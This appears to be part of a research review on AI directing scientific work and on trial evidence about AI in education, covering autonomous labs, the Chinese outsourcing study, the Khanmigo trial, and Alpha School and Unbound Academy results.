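How easily results can be checked is probably only part of the explanation. Mathematicians have published long lists of open problems, so an AI can do important work in mathematics without finding a good question itself. AI companies can also train models on many problems with checkable answers, which may make the models better at this kind of work.

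Many projects combine quick and slow checks. In the battery laboratory, a computer simulation might take an hour, a rapid charging test two weeks, and a storage test three years. The successes so far are a good reason to let an agent choose which simulations to run, but much weaker evidence that it should decide which materials to abandon before the storage results arrive.

### What AI direction could add over several years

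An AI system has no career to protect, so a laboratory could keep it on a slow line of work for five years without expecting a publication every year. It could also work through the night, as robots already do at the A-Lab, a materials laboratory in Berkeley, California. Sisson (2026), in *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7*, reports that the A-Lab runs experiments roughly 100 times as fast as a human researcher and that an AI agent proposes what to do next.

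But when a rack jams or a sample spills, the A-Lab often stops until a graduate student fixes the problem, sometimes remotely. Running experiments faster makes rare faults more frequent. A fault that occurs once in 1,000 experiments would appear about every two years in a laboratory that runs ten a week, and every week in one that runs 1,000 a week. People also set the A-Lab's direction and decide what to test next. Its best-known early paper, which reported dozens of new materials, needed a correction after outside researchers questioned whether the materials were new.

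An agent that works without a break may still give up on a difficult idea. The agent that gave up on its detector after fourteen hours had more than 100 hours left.

An AI might also keep a complete memory of the project. Zitnik and colleagues imagine an AI that links every result to the hypothesis behind it and keeps reviewing those hypotheses as new results arrive, while scientists choose the experiments. If the battery laboratory discovers in November that a testing machine has been faulty since March, scientists could use such a record to find every decision that relied on the machine. In OpenAI's withdrawals, one sign error affected three papers, which shows why it is useful to know which results depend on which.

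The system would also have to use the information it has stored. In the first autonomous run of *Infinity Machine*, the software returned to its default strategies and repeated an earlier failure.

An AI directing research could also pursue many lines of work at once. If all 950 agents in the DNA search ran for the full 21 hours, they did about 20,000 hours of work, or roughly ten working years for one person. In a small example of results building on each other, ScientistTwo improved on the human method for one text-processing problem by 10.9 per cent, then improved on its own method by 9.6 per cent and on the resulting method by 8.2 per cent.

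However, more agents don't necessarily bring more variety. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites studies in which research agents explored a narrower range of questions than people do, and in which teams of agents did worse than their best member.

When agents propose hypotheses faster than laboratories can test them, testing and checking become the bottleneck. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), based on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, identifies the validation of AI-generated ideas as the biggest question for policymakers and science funders.

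The arithmetic limits what faster thinking can do by itself. If a fraction f of a project becomes s times faster, the project takes

1 − f + f/s

of its original time. Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, gives the example of a project in which reading and forming hypotheses take up 5 per cent of the time. Making those steps 100 times faster shortens the whole project by just under 5 per cent. If AI did the same for half of the work, the project would still take slightly more than half as long as before.

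Suppose the agent in the battery laboratory proposes 20 new materials every week, but the laboratory has room to start only 20 storage tests a year. Somebody has to choose about one material in fifty to test, and that choice largely determines what the programme discovers. A mathematician using Lean can avoid this choice by checking everything. Agents have been weakest at choosing what to pursue, so human judgment could become more valuable for a while as agents produce more ideas.

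Laboratories can expand their testing too. Blekhman describes Capable, a San Francisco start-up that says it can go from an AI-designed drug to experimental data in 24 hours. Only one of the six parts of its system designs drugs, and the others include rapid chemical synthesis, quality control, and tests on cells and mice. This approach helps less when the test itself requires waiting. The battery laboratory could buy more shelves and test more materials at once, but each storage test would still take three years.

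## What do trials and long follow-ups show about learning from AI?

In trials, AI often raises pupils' marks while they are using it, but their results on later tests without it range from much better to much worse. Much seems to depend on whether the pupils still do the thinking. In the longest study of pupils who used AI as they liked, exam scores fell sharply. In the longest trial of an AI tutor, scores rose slightly, perhaps because of the extra practice rather than the AI.

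In most of these studies, pupils used AI for work a teacher had set. The AI did not decide what they should learn, so the results are only indirect evidence about putting an AI in charge of a child's education.

### Two short trials with opposite results

One of the most favourable results comes from a physics course at Harvard. As Oreopoulos and Low explain in *One Click Away* (2026), Kestin and colleagues (2025) gave undergraduates two lessons in random order, one in a well-designed class where students actively worked on the material and the other with an AI tutor built for the course. A test immediately after each lesson showed that students had learned about twice as much with the tutor, in less time.

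The comparison is demanding because the class was well taught. But the students were highly motivated, the tutor had been prepared for those particular lessons, and the test came straight afterwards. Two lessons can't show whether students would still work as hard with the tutor in the tenth week or remember more at the end of the year.

An experiment with about 1,000 high-school pupils in Turkey had a very different result. Bastani and colleagues (2025) ran four 90-minute mathematics sessions over one semester, according to Walker, Fesler and colleagues, who reviewed the field for Stanford University in November 2026. Some pupils practised with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, which would give them answers. Others used a guarded version, which drew on guidance from teachers and gave hints instead.

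Pupils who practised with the open chatbot got higher practice marks, but on a later exam without AI they scored 17 per cent lower than pupils who had practised without the chatbot. The guarded version largely avoided this harm. The pupils who did worse after using AI did not think they had learned less.

Pupils took the exam in the same session as the practice, so this trial can't show how much they remembered later either. It does show that the same model can affect learning differently depending on how it responds to a request for help.

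### Trials lasting weeks or months

*Making AI Tutoring Productive*, by Walker and colleagues, describes a trial in which more than 6,000 middle-school pupils in Tennessee practised mathematics on a computer, with or without AI help, and took a test a week later. Pupils with AI worked more slowly and attempted fewer practice questions, but answered a larger share of them correctly. They did no better overall on the later test. The AI improved results on one practised item, but only among pupils who had to answer three questions correctly in a row before moving on.

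In a small trial, 85 Brazilian undergraduates prepared a presentation with either ChatGPT or ordinary study materials, then took a surprise test 45 days later. The ChatGPT users scored lower, but they had also spent only 3.2 hours preparing, compared with 5.8 for the other group, so the trial can't separate the effect of AI from the effect of spending less time on the subject.

An eight-week trial in Sierra Leone with 1,423 pupils in grades 7 and 8 had a more encouraging result. Teachers used Google's Gemini in half of their mathematics lessons. They set the objectives, had pupils work in pairs and led class discussions. Scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. Google was one of the organisations behind the trial. The comparison was with ordinary lessons, so some of the gain may have come from the pair work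 and discussions.

Access to an AI tutor can also do harm. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* reports a randomised trial with 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors at an American university. In comparisons between sections of the same course, access to the tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move a median student to about the 36th percentile. It also lowered participation in the online course system by 0.90 standard deviations. Like the Harvard tutor, this one was part of a university course, so building a tutor into a course does not guarantee that it helps.

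### Two years with a tutor that pupils rarely used

Oreopoulos and Low ran the longest randomised trial so far of an AI tutor in ordinary state schools. The trial covered two school years, from 2024 to 2026, and 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee. In each school, they randomly chose one or two of the three grades to use Khan Academy, an online practice platform, and its AI tutor, Khanmigo. The pupils were behind in mathematics and already attended daily remedial sessions of 25 to 40 minutes.

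Khanmigo gives pupils hints and asks them questions but is set up not to give them answers. It appeared beside each exercise, and pupils could open it with one click. Pupils in the other grades continued with their usual remedial work, which in most schools included other practice software without an AI tutor.

The programme raised mathematics scores by about 0.06 standard deviations per school year, and by 0.08 in the second year. That would move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd or 53rd. Some pupils caught up and left the remedial sessions, but Oreopoulos and Low kept them in the comparison because excluding them would have understated the programme's effect. They estimate an effect of 0.14 standard deviations for a pupil who took part throughout the second year.

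The AI may have had little to do with this gain. Earlier research on Khan Academy without Khanmigo found similar gains per hour of practice. Pupils also seldom used the tutor, according to message records from the second year. Although 96 per cent tried it at least once, the median pupil messaged it on only a third of practice days and in only 17 per cent of exercise sessions that contained a mistake.

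| What pupils sent to Khanmigo | Share of messages |
|---|---|
| A bare answer to one of its questions | 39.4% |
| A click on a suggested prompt | 24.2% |
| A mathematical question or a step of reasoning | 14.5% |
| A low-effort reply, such as "idk" | 12.6% |
| Something off-topic, such as a request for a joke | 9.3% |

In January 2026, Khan Academy made its AI tutor open by default. Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how often pupils wrote to it.

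The trial is therefore better evidence of the effect of offering a tutor than of the effect of being tutored. It also doesn't show how long the gains last. Pupils from the first year's programme had no detectable advantage the following autumn, but their initial gain was so small that the trial would probably have missed any remaining advantage.

Low use also undermined a year-long trial of an AI reading tutor in two American school districts. Chalkbeat's *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem* (2026) reports that pupils were supposed to complete two 30-minute sessions a week, some of them with a person on hand to encourage them. According to LA School Report, they averaged about two minutes a week in one district and five in the other, which is about 3 and 8 per cent of the intended time.

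### Thirty months in a Chinese county

Pupils who ignore an AI tutor may still want a chatbot to do their homework. Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, studied what happened when 26,811 pupils in grades 7 to 12 in one county in central China began using AI on their own. The exam records covered 30 months between September 2022 and June 2025. By the end, about 80 per cent of pupils said they used generative AI, mostly general chatbots such as Doubao and DeepSeek.

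The schools' computer system recorded homework marks and the time between opening an assignment and submitting it. Pupils also took monthly exams without books or AI. Six months or so after a pupil started using AI, the average effects were large:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Homework marks | Up 18% |
| Time per assignment | Down from 64 to 45 minutes |
| Monthly exam scores | Down 20% |

Homework marks had been a reasonable proxy measure before, since pupils with better marks also tended to do better in exams. But among AI users with above-average homework marks, higher marks went with lower exam scores, a clear case of Goodhart's law.

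The county also has two high-stakes exams, one for entry to senior high school and one for entry to university. Strömberg and colleagues estimate that pupils who had used AI for at least two years scored 24 per cent lower on the first and 18 per cent lower on the second than they would have without it. Across all AI users, most of whom had started more recently, the average loss was about 7 per cent on each exam.

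Monthly exam scores fell sooner because those exams test recent lessons, while the entrance exams cover several years. If the full loss is 24 per cent and an exam draws equally on six terms of work, a pupil who used AI for only the last term would lose about a sixth of that, or 4 per cent. A study that measured entrance exam scores after only one term of AI use would miss most of the eventual loss.

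### How the comparison works

Pupils were not randomly assigned to use AI, and comparing users with non-users at a single moment could mislead, because the two groups might have differed all along. Strömberg and colleagues instead compared how each group's scores changed. For pupils who started in a given month, the estimated effect is

(change in users' scores) − (change in non-users' scores over the same months)

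Suppose the average score of pupils who use AI falls from 100 in February to 82 in September, while the average of pupils who never used it falls from 100 to 98 because the exams became harder. The estimated effect of using AI is −18 − (−2) = −16 points.

Because pupils started at different times, the researchers made this calculation separately for each starting month and averaged the results. They compared each group with pupils who had not started by the end of the study. Using pupils who had started earlier as the comparison could have hidden part of the loss, because those pupils' scores might still have been falling.

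The method depends on the *parallel-trends assumption*, which is that users' scores would have changed in the same way as non-users' scores if the users had never started. Nobody can observe this directly, but there is good evidence for it from before the starting date, when the two groups' scores differed by only about 0.2 per cent and moved together from month to month. The groups were also similar in family income, sex and other recorded characteristics.

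Similar scores beforehand can't rule out another cause that arose when the pupil started using AI. The World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital* gives the example of parents who leave to work elsewhere. Their child might study less and also turn to a chatbot for help. But if one in ten new users had a shock like this, and it lowered each one's score by 20 per cent, the group's average would fall by only 2 per cent.

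Strömberg and colleagues add that exam averages almost never fell by 20 per cent in six months among pupils without AI, so illness or family trouble is unlikely to explain most of the loss. This comparison is weaker evidence against changes that nearly always bring AI too, such as getting a first smartphone, which also brings games and videos. A new phone would not explain why homework marks rose as pupils spent less time on homework, but it could explain some of the fall in exam scores.

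### Doubts about the starting dates and the size of the loss

In June 2025, pupils reported when they had started using AI, in some cases more than two years after they started. Teachers told them to look up when they had registered for each AI tool, but nobody checked that they did. If many had given dates that were too late, their scores would have begun to fall before the reported start, and the researchers found no sign of that. Dates that were too early would make the loss seem to build up more slowly than it did.

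The earliest dates are hard to believe. Some pupils reported starting to use AI in September or October 2022, but ChatGPT was not publicly released until that November, and Doubao not until August 2023. Yet the estimated loss for the earliest starters had reached about 25 per cent by early 2023. A few may have found an earlier tool, but schoolchildren seem unlikely to have outsourced enough work by then to lose that much.

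This matters for two of the study's best-known findings, the entrance-exam losses of 18 and 24 per cent. They come from pupils who said they had started using AI by about June 2023, when it was still rare in the county. Pupils also took these exams only once or twice, so the researchers could not check for parallel trends as they did with the monthly exams. The loss of about 7 per cent across all users is smaller but depends less on these early dates.

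The harm also shrank over time. Pupils who reached the point five months after starting to use AI in early 2023 had lost about 25 per cent on monthly exams, compared with 16 per cent for those who reached it in June 2025. The loss shrank even within the group that reported starting in October 2022, so a change in the kind of pupil using AI is probably not the reason. Pupils or teachers may have adapted. But the trend begins with the least believable start dates, so it is weak evidence that the harm is going away on its own.

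The size of the loss is also surprising. A 20 per cent fall in the average monthly exam score equals 1.4 standard deviations, which the World Bank calls extraordinarily large for education research. Part of this comes from averaging over seven to nine subjects, which narrows the differences between pupils and so shrinks the standard deviation. In mathematics alone the loss was 0.84 standard deviations, still enough to move a pupil from the middle to about the 20th percentile.

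Pupils spent two or three fewer hours a week on homework, which is only 5 or 6 per cent of total study time. Strömberg and colleagues suggest that practice questions teach more than other kinds of study, and that pupils who outsource homework probably outsource classwork as well. Both explanations are plausible, but the study did not measure either. The evidence supports the direction of the result much better than its exact size, and results may differ in other counties or countries.

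### The pupils who kept doing the work

*Outsourcing* here means having AI do the work an exercise was meant to make the pupil do. Strömberg and colleagues could not watch pupils do their homework, so they inferred outsourcing from how quickly they finished. Pupils without AI generally needed at least 50 minutes for an assignment. Among pupils who had used AI for more than five months, 81 per cent finished in less time, and these pupils had high homework marks but very low exam scores.

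The other 19 per cent took between 50 and 65 minutes. Their exam scores were close to those of non-users who spent the same time, and their homework marks were higher. They had not been unusually good pupils before they started using AI, so prior ability alone does not explain the result. But they may have been more closely supervised at home or better at using AI to study, so making everyone else spend 60 minutes on homework might not produce the same result.

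*The 50 Percent Problem*, an essay critical of AI in schools, disputes some readers' view that this is evidence that AI helps pupils who use it intelligently. Its author asked Strömberg about the pupils at the top of the chart, who used AI, spent at least 75 minutes on homework and did very well. Only 20 pupils fit that description, each for a single month. For the larger group who kept up their effort, the data show little harm but no gain in exam scores.

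Losses were larger among heavier users, rising from about 5 per cent for pupils who reported up to an hour of AI a week to about 30 per cent for those who reported five hours or more. The strongest third of pupils lost 24 per cent, compared with 16 per cent for the weakest third. Losses ranged from 9 per cent in Chinese to 27 per cent in social sciences such as politics and geography. Most trials of AI in education have studied mathematics, programming or foreign languages, so they may have missed the subjects in which pupils lose most.

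Schools had little chance of noticing the problem early. By June 2024 AI had lowered the county's average exam score by only about 3.4 per cent, because few pupils had started using it. A year later it had lowered the average by 9.9 per cent. Each teacher usually saw one subject, and a fall of this size in a single subject happened in about 4 per cent of cases even among pupils without AI, or roughly two pupils in a class of 55. The evidence was in the combined records of all subjects, which few teachers had a reason to examine.

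### Similar signs in American mathematics

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian and colleagues, June 2026) uses different data, from the online mathematics platform ALEKS, and has a different weakness. According to FutureEd's *Math Students May Learn Less Using AI*, the study runs from before the release of ChatGPT until near the end of 2025. It compares word problems, which pupils can paste into a chatbot, with graphing problems, which pupils have to answer by drawing on the platform themselves.

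After ChatGPT appeared, high-school pupils spent 31 per cent less time on word problems and college students spent 27 per cent less, but time spent on graphing problems hardly changed. Under supervision, students took as long over word problems as they had before ChatGPT. They also got fewer word problems right in supervised college placement tests, although their unsupervised answers had improved. Their results on graphing problems did not decline, so a general fall in mathematical ability is an unlikely explanation.

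The size of the decline is less certain. FutureEd reports that correct answers to word problems on supervised tests fell from about 80 to 60 per cent. Walker and colleagues report that the odds of a correct answer fell by about 25 per cent relative to graphing problems. Starting from 80 per cent, that would be a drop to only 75 per cent.

The researchers could not see whether anyone used AI, whereas Strömberg and colleagues knew who said they did but not how they used it. A smartphone or a family crisis might explain some of the Chinese result, but neither would affect word problems without also affecting graphing problems. Together, the two studies make a stronger case for outsourcing as the explanation than either would alone.

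### Why the results differ

The results look contradictory only if AI is treated as a single kind of teaching.

| Where | What the AI did | Who was in charge | Later test results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard | Taught a lesson prepared for the course | The course's teachers | Gains about twice as large as in class |
| Turkey, open chatbot | Gave answers on request | Pupils, within school sessions | 17% lower |
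| Turkey, guarded tutor | Gave hints based on teachers' guidance | Teachers, through the tool's design | Harm largely avoided |
| Sierra Leone | Helped pairs of pupils meet set objectives | Teachers, during lessons | 0.26 standard deviations higher |
| Tennessee | Gave hints when pupils asked | Teachers set the sessions, pupils chose whether to ask | 0.06 standard deviations higher per year |
| China | Whatever pupils asked | Pupils, mostly at home | 20% lower within about six months |

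The clearest difference is whether the pupil or the AI does the thinking. When the AI supplies the answer, the pupil can hand in good work without practising anything. Walker and colleagues cite a trial with 211 American undergraduates in which those who mainly used AI for explanations kept more of their gains than those who had it draft their essays. This evidence is only suggestive, because the students chose how to use the AI.

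The tool's design also matters, but withholding answers is not always best. In another trial in the same review, 199 college students learned more when GPT-5 immediately gave the correct answer with an explanation than when it began with encouragement and hints. These students received feedback after attempting a task, whereas the Turkish pupils could ask for an answer before trying. An answer may help a student who has already tried and harm one who hasn't, though the two trials differed in many other ways.

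Supervision affects how much pupils use a tool and what they use it for. The teachers in Sierra Leone built the AI into their lessons, while pupils in Tennessee had to attend the sessions but could choose whether to ask for help. Strömberg and colleagues mention earlier trials of learning software in rural China that worked well only when staff followed the programme and closely monitored its use.

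An average over all these uses would mean little. The most prominent attempt to calculate one, a 2025 analysis of 51 studies, reported that ChatGPT had large benefits for learning, but the journal has since retracted it, according to the National Education Policy Center. Walker and colleagues found 52 studies up to June 2026 with strong evidence about cause and effect, and concluded that they do not yet show whether AI tools produce long-term learning gains.

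### What carries over to an AI that directs lessons

The best long-run results come from an older kind of software, which gives each pupil exercises at the right level without a chatbot. Muralidharan and Singh (2025) studied such software in India and, according to Strömberg and colleagues, found strong short- and long-run gains in mathematics and Hindi among middle-school pupils. They also stressed the importance of learning time and close monitoring.

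These programs come closer than a chatbot to directing a child's education, because they choose the next exercise. In another trial that Walker and colleagues review, Chung and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of that choice with 770 high-school pupils in Taiwan. All the pupils had the same AI tutor during a five-month programming course. For one group, an AI system chose the order of practice problems based on each pupil's behaviour, while the other group went from easy to hard. The first group scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a test taken without AI.

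So software can make some useful decisions about what to practice over several months. But people had set the course and the final test, and choosing the next programming exercise is a much smaller decision than choosing whether a child should study programming.

The evidence on outsourcing may matter even more when software is in charge. If a pupil gets good marks by having a chatbot do her work, software that decides what she studies next based only on marks will move her on to harder work, which gives her another reason to use the chatbot. With each new topic, she is missing more of what she needs to understand it.

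An AI in charge could also be stricter than the tools in these studies. It could require pupils to attempt a problem before getting help, or keep them from moving on until they have solved one under supervision. Pupils in Tennessee could ignore Khanmigo and those in China could avoid tutoring tools, so their results don't show how well a stricter system would work. Schools where software already directs lessons, such as Alpha School, are a closer test.

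Teachers can outsource their thinking too. In a one-semester trial in Turkey, also from the review by Walker and colleagues, 193 teachers either received an AI assistant or taught as usual. Those with the assistant mostly used it to produce teaching materials, which they accepted with little revision. Their pupils became less motivated and less confident, even though nobody had told them about the AI. Exam scores did not change on average, but they fell among pupils of weaker teachers, possibly because those teachers were least able to spot poor material. A school that relies on teachers to correct an AI's decisions could have the same problem.

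Very little of this evidence concerns young children. The Chinese pupils were in grade 7 or above, and most of the trials in the Stanford review took place in colleges or universities. On ALEKS, the time fifth-graders spent on word problems hardly changed after ChatGPT appeared. Ten-year-olds may be less inclined to have a chatbot do their work, or fewer of them may simply have had one.

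## What has happened in schools where software directs the lessons?

Schools where software directs the lessons have reported strong test results for pupils they selected, but early results for less selected pupils have been poor. The Alpha School network advertises that its pupils learn more than twice as fast as their peers. Alpha chooses its pupils and rewards them for good work, so outsiders can't yet tell how much the software contributes. Unbound Academy, a free online school on the same model, finished its first year far below its founders' forecast.

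### A day at Alpha School

Alpha had 46 campuses by November 2026 and charged up to $75,000 a year, as Krudy and Miller report in *Can AI Teach a Day’s Lessons in Two Hours?* Most campuses are small. *Wealthy parents pay $75,000 for Alpha’s two-hour AI school day* (Arshad, 2026) cites an estimate of about 1,500 pupils, or roughly 30 per campus.

Pupils at Alpha's schools are supposed to spend two hours each morning on academic software and the afternoon in workshops on skills such as public speaking. Alpha employs "guides" instead of subject teachers. The guides motivate pupils but do not plan lessons or mark homework. They earn at least $100,000 a year, according to Axios' *AI-powered Alpha Schools expands to 50 campuses* (2026).

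The blog Astral Codex Ten (2025) published an account by a parent of three pupils at Alpha's school for gifted children. Every morning the software assigned each child 8 to 12 lessons, most of them in ordinary commercial learning apps. A lesson usually consisted of a short video and a set of problems, with an explanation after each wrong answer. A child who scored above 80 per cent got credit for the lesson. A child who kept making mistakes had to book a video call with a remote teacher. With breaks, the session lasted until about noon.

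Alpha also rewards pupils with tokens, which they can exchange for prizes. The parent considered these rewards at least as important as the technology, and noted that the school had about one guide for every five pupils.

### What the software decides

| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Which lessons a pupil must do today, and at what level | Software |
| When to bring back a topic for review | Software |
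| Whether a pupil has mastered a lesson | Software, using a pass mark that people set |
| The order of the day's lessons, and any extra ones | The pupil |
| Subjects, learning apps, growth targets and rewards | Alpha's staff |
| How to encourage a pupil who is stuck or bored | Guides |
| Whether a child joins or leaves | The school and the family |

This is the third level on the ladder of delegation, where the software chooses steps towards goals that people set. It makes more decisions than the Taiwanese system that chose the order of programming exercises, because it covers all the core subjects for years. But it does not decide what is worth learning, and it controls less than half of the school day.

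### What "twice as fast" means

Alpha measures progress with MAP Growth, a test that millions of American pupils take several times a year. The test's publisher provides the typical gain for pupils in the same grade with the same starting score. Alpha divides a pupil's actual gain by this typical gain, so a third-grader who gains 14 points when 7 is typical has "2x growth". Alpha advertises an average of 2.6x.

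Piper (2026) points out in *Why parents love a school with bogus numbers* that the ratio means almost nothing when the typical gain is tiny. A ninth-grader who reads better than 90 per cent of peers typically gains only 0.23 points between autumn and spring. A gain of 2 points, which could easily be chance, counts as almost 9x growth.

According to an Alpha parent whom Piper cites, the school averages such ratios across pupils. If that ninth-grader gains 2 points and the third-grader makes the typical gain of 7, the average ratio is about 4.8x. But their combined gain of 9 points is only 1.2x the typical total of 7.23.

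In October, the *New York Times* reported on test data that Alpha supplied. Only 42 per cent of pupils met the 2x goal in both mathematics and reading. Up to grade 8, about half of pupils missed the goal in mathematics and a fifth missed it in reading. Among pupils who started in the bottom half nationally in mathematics, 37 per cent met the mathematics goal by winter.

These figures contradict the promise that pupils will learn twice as fast, but they don't show that pupils learned slowly. If the typical gain is 7 points and gains vary with a standard deviation of 7, only about 16 per cent of ordinary pupils would reach 2x. If the typical gain is 2 points with the same variation, 39 per cent would. About half the pupils reached 2x in mathematics, which is probably more than would in ordinary schools, but how much more depends on the pupils' ages and starting scores.

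### Did the school make these pupils successful, or choose them?

If a school admits children who would have learned quickly anywhere, its results will look good even if its teaching is ordinary. Austin Scholar, in *The science behind Alpha’s amazing results*, a newsletter written from inside Alpha, attributes no part of the results to this effect and describes the Austin campus as having no selective admission. The school's application pages and its staff's interviews suggest otherwise. Meyer, in *Does Alpha School Work for Regular Kids?*, found these conditions, among others:

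- Parents must take part in an interview and, at most campuses, pay at least $40,000 a year.
- The child must spend a trial day at the school and want to attend.
- The child must function "within a typical range of ability and independence".
- No previous school may have suspended or expelled the child for bad behaviour.
- The child must be "coachable", which includes being willing to take feedback.

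A parent commenting on *Alpha School's Secret Sauce*, an article by the public-school teacher fivetwelvethirteen, argued that the selection of pupils can explain high scores but not fast growth. The parent's daughter started the year at 213 points in mathematics, better than 97 per cent of her peers. Pupils with that score typically reach 220 by winter, but she reached 230.

Libby Hills, who runs the education research firm EdTechnical, told Krudy and Miller that Alpha's comparisons adjust only for scores at the start of the autumn term. That adjustment is a good answer to people who look only at final scores, but two children who start with the same score can still differ in how hard they work, how much help they get at home and how quickly they were already improving.

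Suppose pupils with a certain autumn score typically gain 7 points, but those with ambitious, well-off parents gain 10 at any school. If Alpha's pupils have such parents and gain 14, the school will report 2x growth, but it will have contributed only 4 points, not 7. Comparing pupils' growth at Alpha with their growth before they joined, as the teacher suggests, would remove some of this error.

Alpha also offers pupils large prizes for doing well on the tests, Piper reports, so they may try harder than the pupils in the national comparison. Some of the effect on their measured progress would cancel out if they tried equally hard in autumn and winter, but if they tried harder in winter, the resulting rise in scores would look like learning.

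Selection can also continue after admission. If pupils who fall behind leave before the winter test, the average growth of those who remain will rise. Researchers would need every pupil's scores, including those of leavers, to check this, but Alpha has not published its underlying data. Andrew McEachin, who helped develop the MAP system, told Scientific American (*Alpha School wants AI to teach a billion kids. Should it?*) that researchers can't tell from such results whether a particular school or programme is the cause.

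### The case for Alpha

Carl Hendrick, a learning scientist at Alpha, argues that many children don't get a good teacher. He told Scientific American that teacher quality often varies more within schools than between them, and that nobody can copy a good teacher into every classroom. When a company finds a better way to explain fractions, it can update its software everywhere at once. Software can also give feedback much faster than a teacher who marks assignments one by one.

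Kelly Miller, an outside researcher who co-authored the Harvard tutor trial, thinks Alpha's emphasis on active learning is better than what most schools offer. But she uses AI for basic material so that she can spend class time with her students on harder work, and she doubts the value of a school without that relationship between teacher and student. Greg Kestin, the trial's lead author, worries that pupils who learn and take tests under similar conditions may be unable to use their knowledge elsewhere.

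Scientific American also describes a 2025 review of 28 studies with almost 5,000 school pupils. The review found that AI-driven tutoring systems generally helped, but had almost no advantage over simpler software that also made pupils work actively.

Updating every classroom at once also spreads mistakes. Former employees told the news site 404 Media that Alpha's AI had produced faulty lesson plans, and according to internal documents, the plans sometimes did more harm than good. An Alpha spokesperson told Scientific American that Hendrick's team constantly looks for such weaknesses.

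### Software or motivation?

In the 2025–26 school year, Alpha replaced a platform that used hardly any generative AI with TimeBack, which uses it widely. If the software were the main reason for Alpha's results, a big improvement in it should have raised them. A teacher writing at fivetwelvethirteen compared the published figures and found average growth of 2.6x before the change, then about 2.5x in mathematics and 2.8x in reading.

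The teacher concluded that motivation matters more than technology. But the figures are rough averages and cover only the first few months of a new system. The parent whose daughter reached 230 points thought TimeBack was clearly better but still full of bugs, and noted that pupils already near the top have less room to speed up.

An early trial of Alpha's software at home is consistent with the teacher's comparison. According to Astral Codex Ten, children used it for about two hours a day and made only typical progress. That would still be a good result for two hours of work. But these children didn't have Alpha's guides, classmates or daily routine, which suggests that the campuses add something the software can't provide alone. On the school's website, Alpha's principal, Joe Liemandt, describes the model as 10% technology and 90% motivation.

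### Less selected pupils

Alpha's leaders often cite their campus in Brownsville, a poorer Texan city where they charge $10,000 a year. Unbound Academy's *New Charter School Proposal Application*, which Alpha's founders filed in Utah, claims that low-income pupils in Brownsville rose from the 31st percentile to the 84th in mathematics and the 71st in reading. Another claim is that mastery rose from 30 to 80 per cent across grades, but the Texas Tribune's *Alpha School eligible for Texas voucher money despite rejected charter bid* (2026) quotes an education professor who found that Alpha's published report showed this improvement only for second-graders.

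Alpha also worked with Texas Preparatory School, a public charter school in Austin. An Alpha leader told state officials that 50 to 60 per cent of its pupils were now passing state exams. State results show that the pass rate rose only from 19 to 21 per cent, while the share of pupils working at grade level fell from 10 per cent to zero. The school was already at risk of closure before the partnership, so other problems may have affected its results.

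### Unbound Academy's first year

Unbound Academy opened in autumn 2025 for pupils in grades 4 to 8, after Arizona's charter board approved it by four votes to three. It is free and accepts all eligible applicants without asking for test scores. Pupils study online from home, with academic work from 8:30 to 11 and workshops after lunch. Certified teachers appear on screen. But before the school opened, Price, the co-founder of Alpha and Unbound, told Education Week that the teachers would monitor and motivate pupils rather than teach mathematics.

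The founders told the state that at least 90 per cent of pupils would become proficient, meaning they would meet the state's standard for their grade. They expected this to take two or three years and set the first-year target about halfway between the expected starting level and 90 per cent.

| Subject | Expected starting level | First-year forecast | Result | State average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
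| Mathematics | 34% | 60% | 10% | 34% |
| English | 40% | 65% | 28% | 42% |

Meyer, who assembled these figures, works for Amplify, another education company, but the Texas Tribune separately reported the same forecasts and results. Both used preliminary scores that the school's board had seen, so the official figures for Unbound could differ. In Arizona's official results, released in November, the statewide pass rate in mathematics was 33 per cent, according to The Phoenix Focal's *Arizona Test Scores Inch Up, But Math Recovery Still Lags Behind Reading* (2026).

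### What the gap can prove

The forecast was wrong, and chance is a poor explanation for the error. Even if only 50 pupils took the mathematics test, and each had a 34 per cent chance of passing, a pass rate of 10 per cent or less would occur fewer than once in 1,000 times.

The forecast was also extremely ambitious. If scores follow a bell curve, the average pupil is 0.41 standard deviations below the pass mark when 34 per cent pass, and 0.25 above it when 60 per cent pass. Unbound therefore needed to raise scores by about 0.67 standard deviations in one year, on top of normal progress. The programme with Khan Academy's AI tutor in Tennessee raised them by about 0.06 a year.

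The gap can't show whether pupils learned more or less than they would have elsewhere, because nobody has published their starting level. Meyer accepts that they may have started well below the level in the application. The same calculation shows how much this matters in mathematics:

| Share proficient at the start | What a result of 10% would mean, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 5% | A gain of 0.36 |
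| 10% | Normal progress |
| 20% | A loss of 0.44 |
| 34% | A loss of 0.87 |

Unbound's year would have been excellent, despite its poor results, if the figure were 5 per cent, and disastrous if it were 34 per cent. Families whose children are struggling may be especially willing to try a new online school, so selection could make Unbound look worse than it is, just as it could make Alpha look better than it is.

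Arizona could narrow this range by checking the pupils' state test scores from the previous spring and comparing their progress with that of pupils elsewhere who had the same scores. This would rule out some of these starting levels, but it would not account for differences in motivation and family life.

Unbound also differs from Alpha in more than its lack of selection. Its pupils work at home, and it planned in its application to have one guide per 33 pupils, compared with about one per five at Alpha. Any new school can also have an unusually bad first year. The results are strong evidence against the founders' forecast and a reason to doubt that the model works for almost every child, but they are therefore much weaker evidence about whether Alpha helps the pupils it selects.

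One year is also too short to test the founders' claim in the Utah application that the model would bring pupils who start behind up to grade level in two to three years. Results for the same pupils in 2027 and 2028 would be a fairer test, provided the school also counts those who leave.

### What an admission lottery would settle

Suppose 300 children apply to a school with 150 places, and the school draws names at random. All 300 families wanted a place, so winners and losers should be similar in motivation, income and ability. Researchers could then follow both groups, wherever they go to school, and compare their results on a test that carries no prizes.

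Some winners will decline their place and some losers may get in later. If winners score D higher on average, and the share who attend is p₁ among winners and p₀ among losers, the effect of attending is

D / (p₁ − p₀)

When lottery winners score 0.15 standard deviations above losers, and 80 per cent of winners attend compared with 5 per cent of losers, the effect of attending is 0.15/(0.80 − 0.05) = 0.20 standard deviations. This assumes that winning the lottery affects scores only through attendance.

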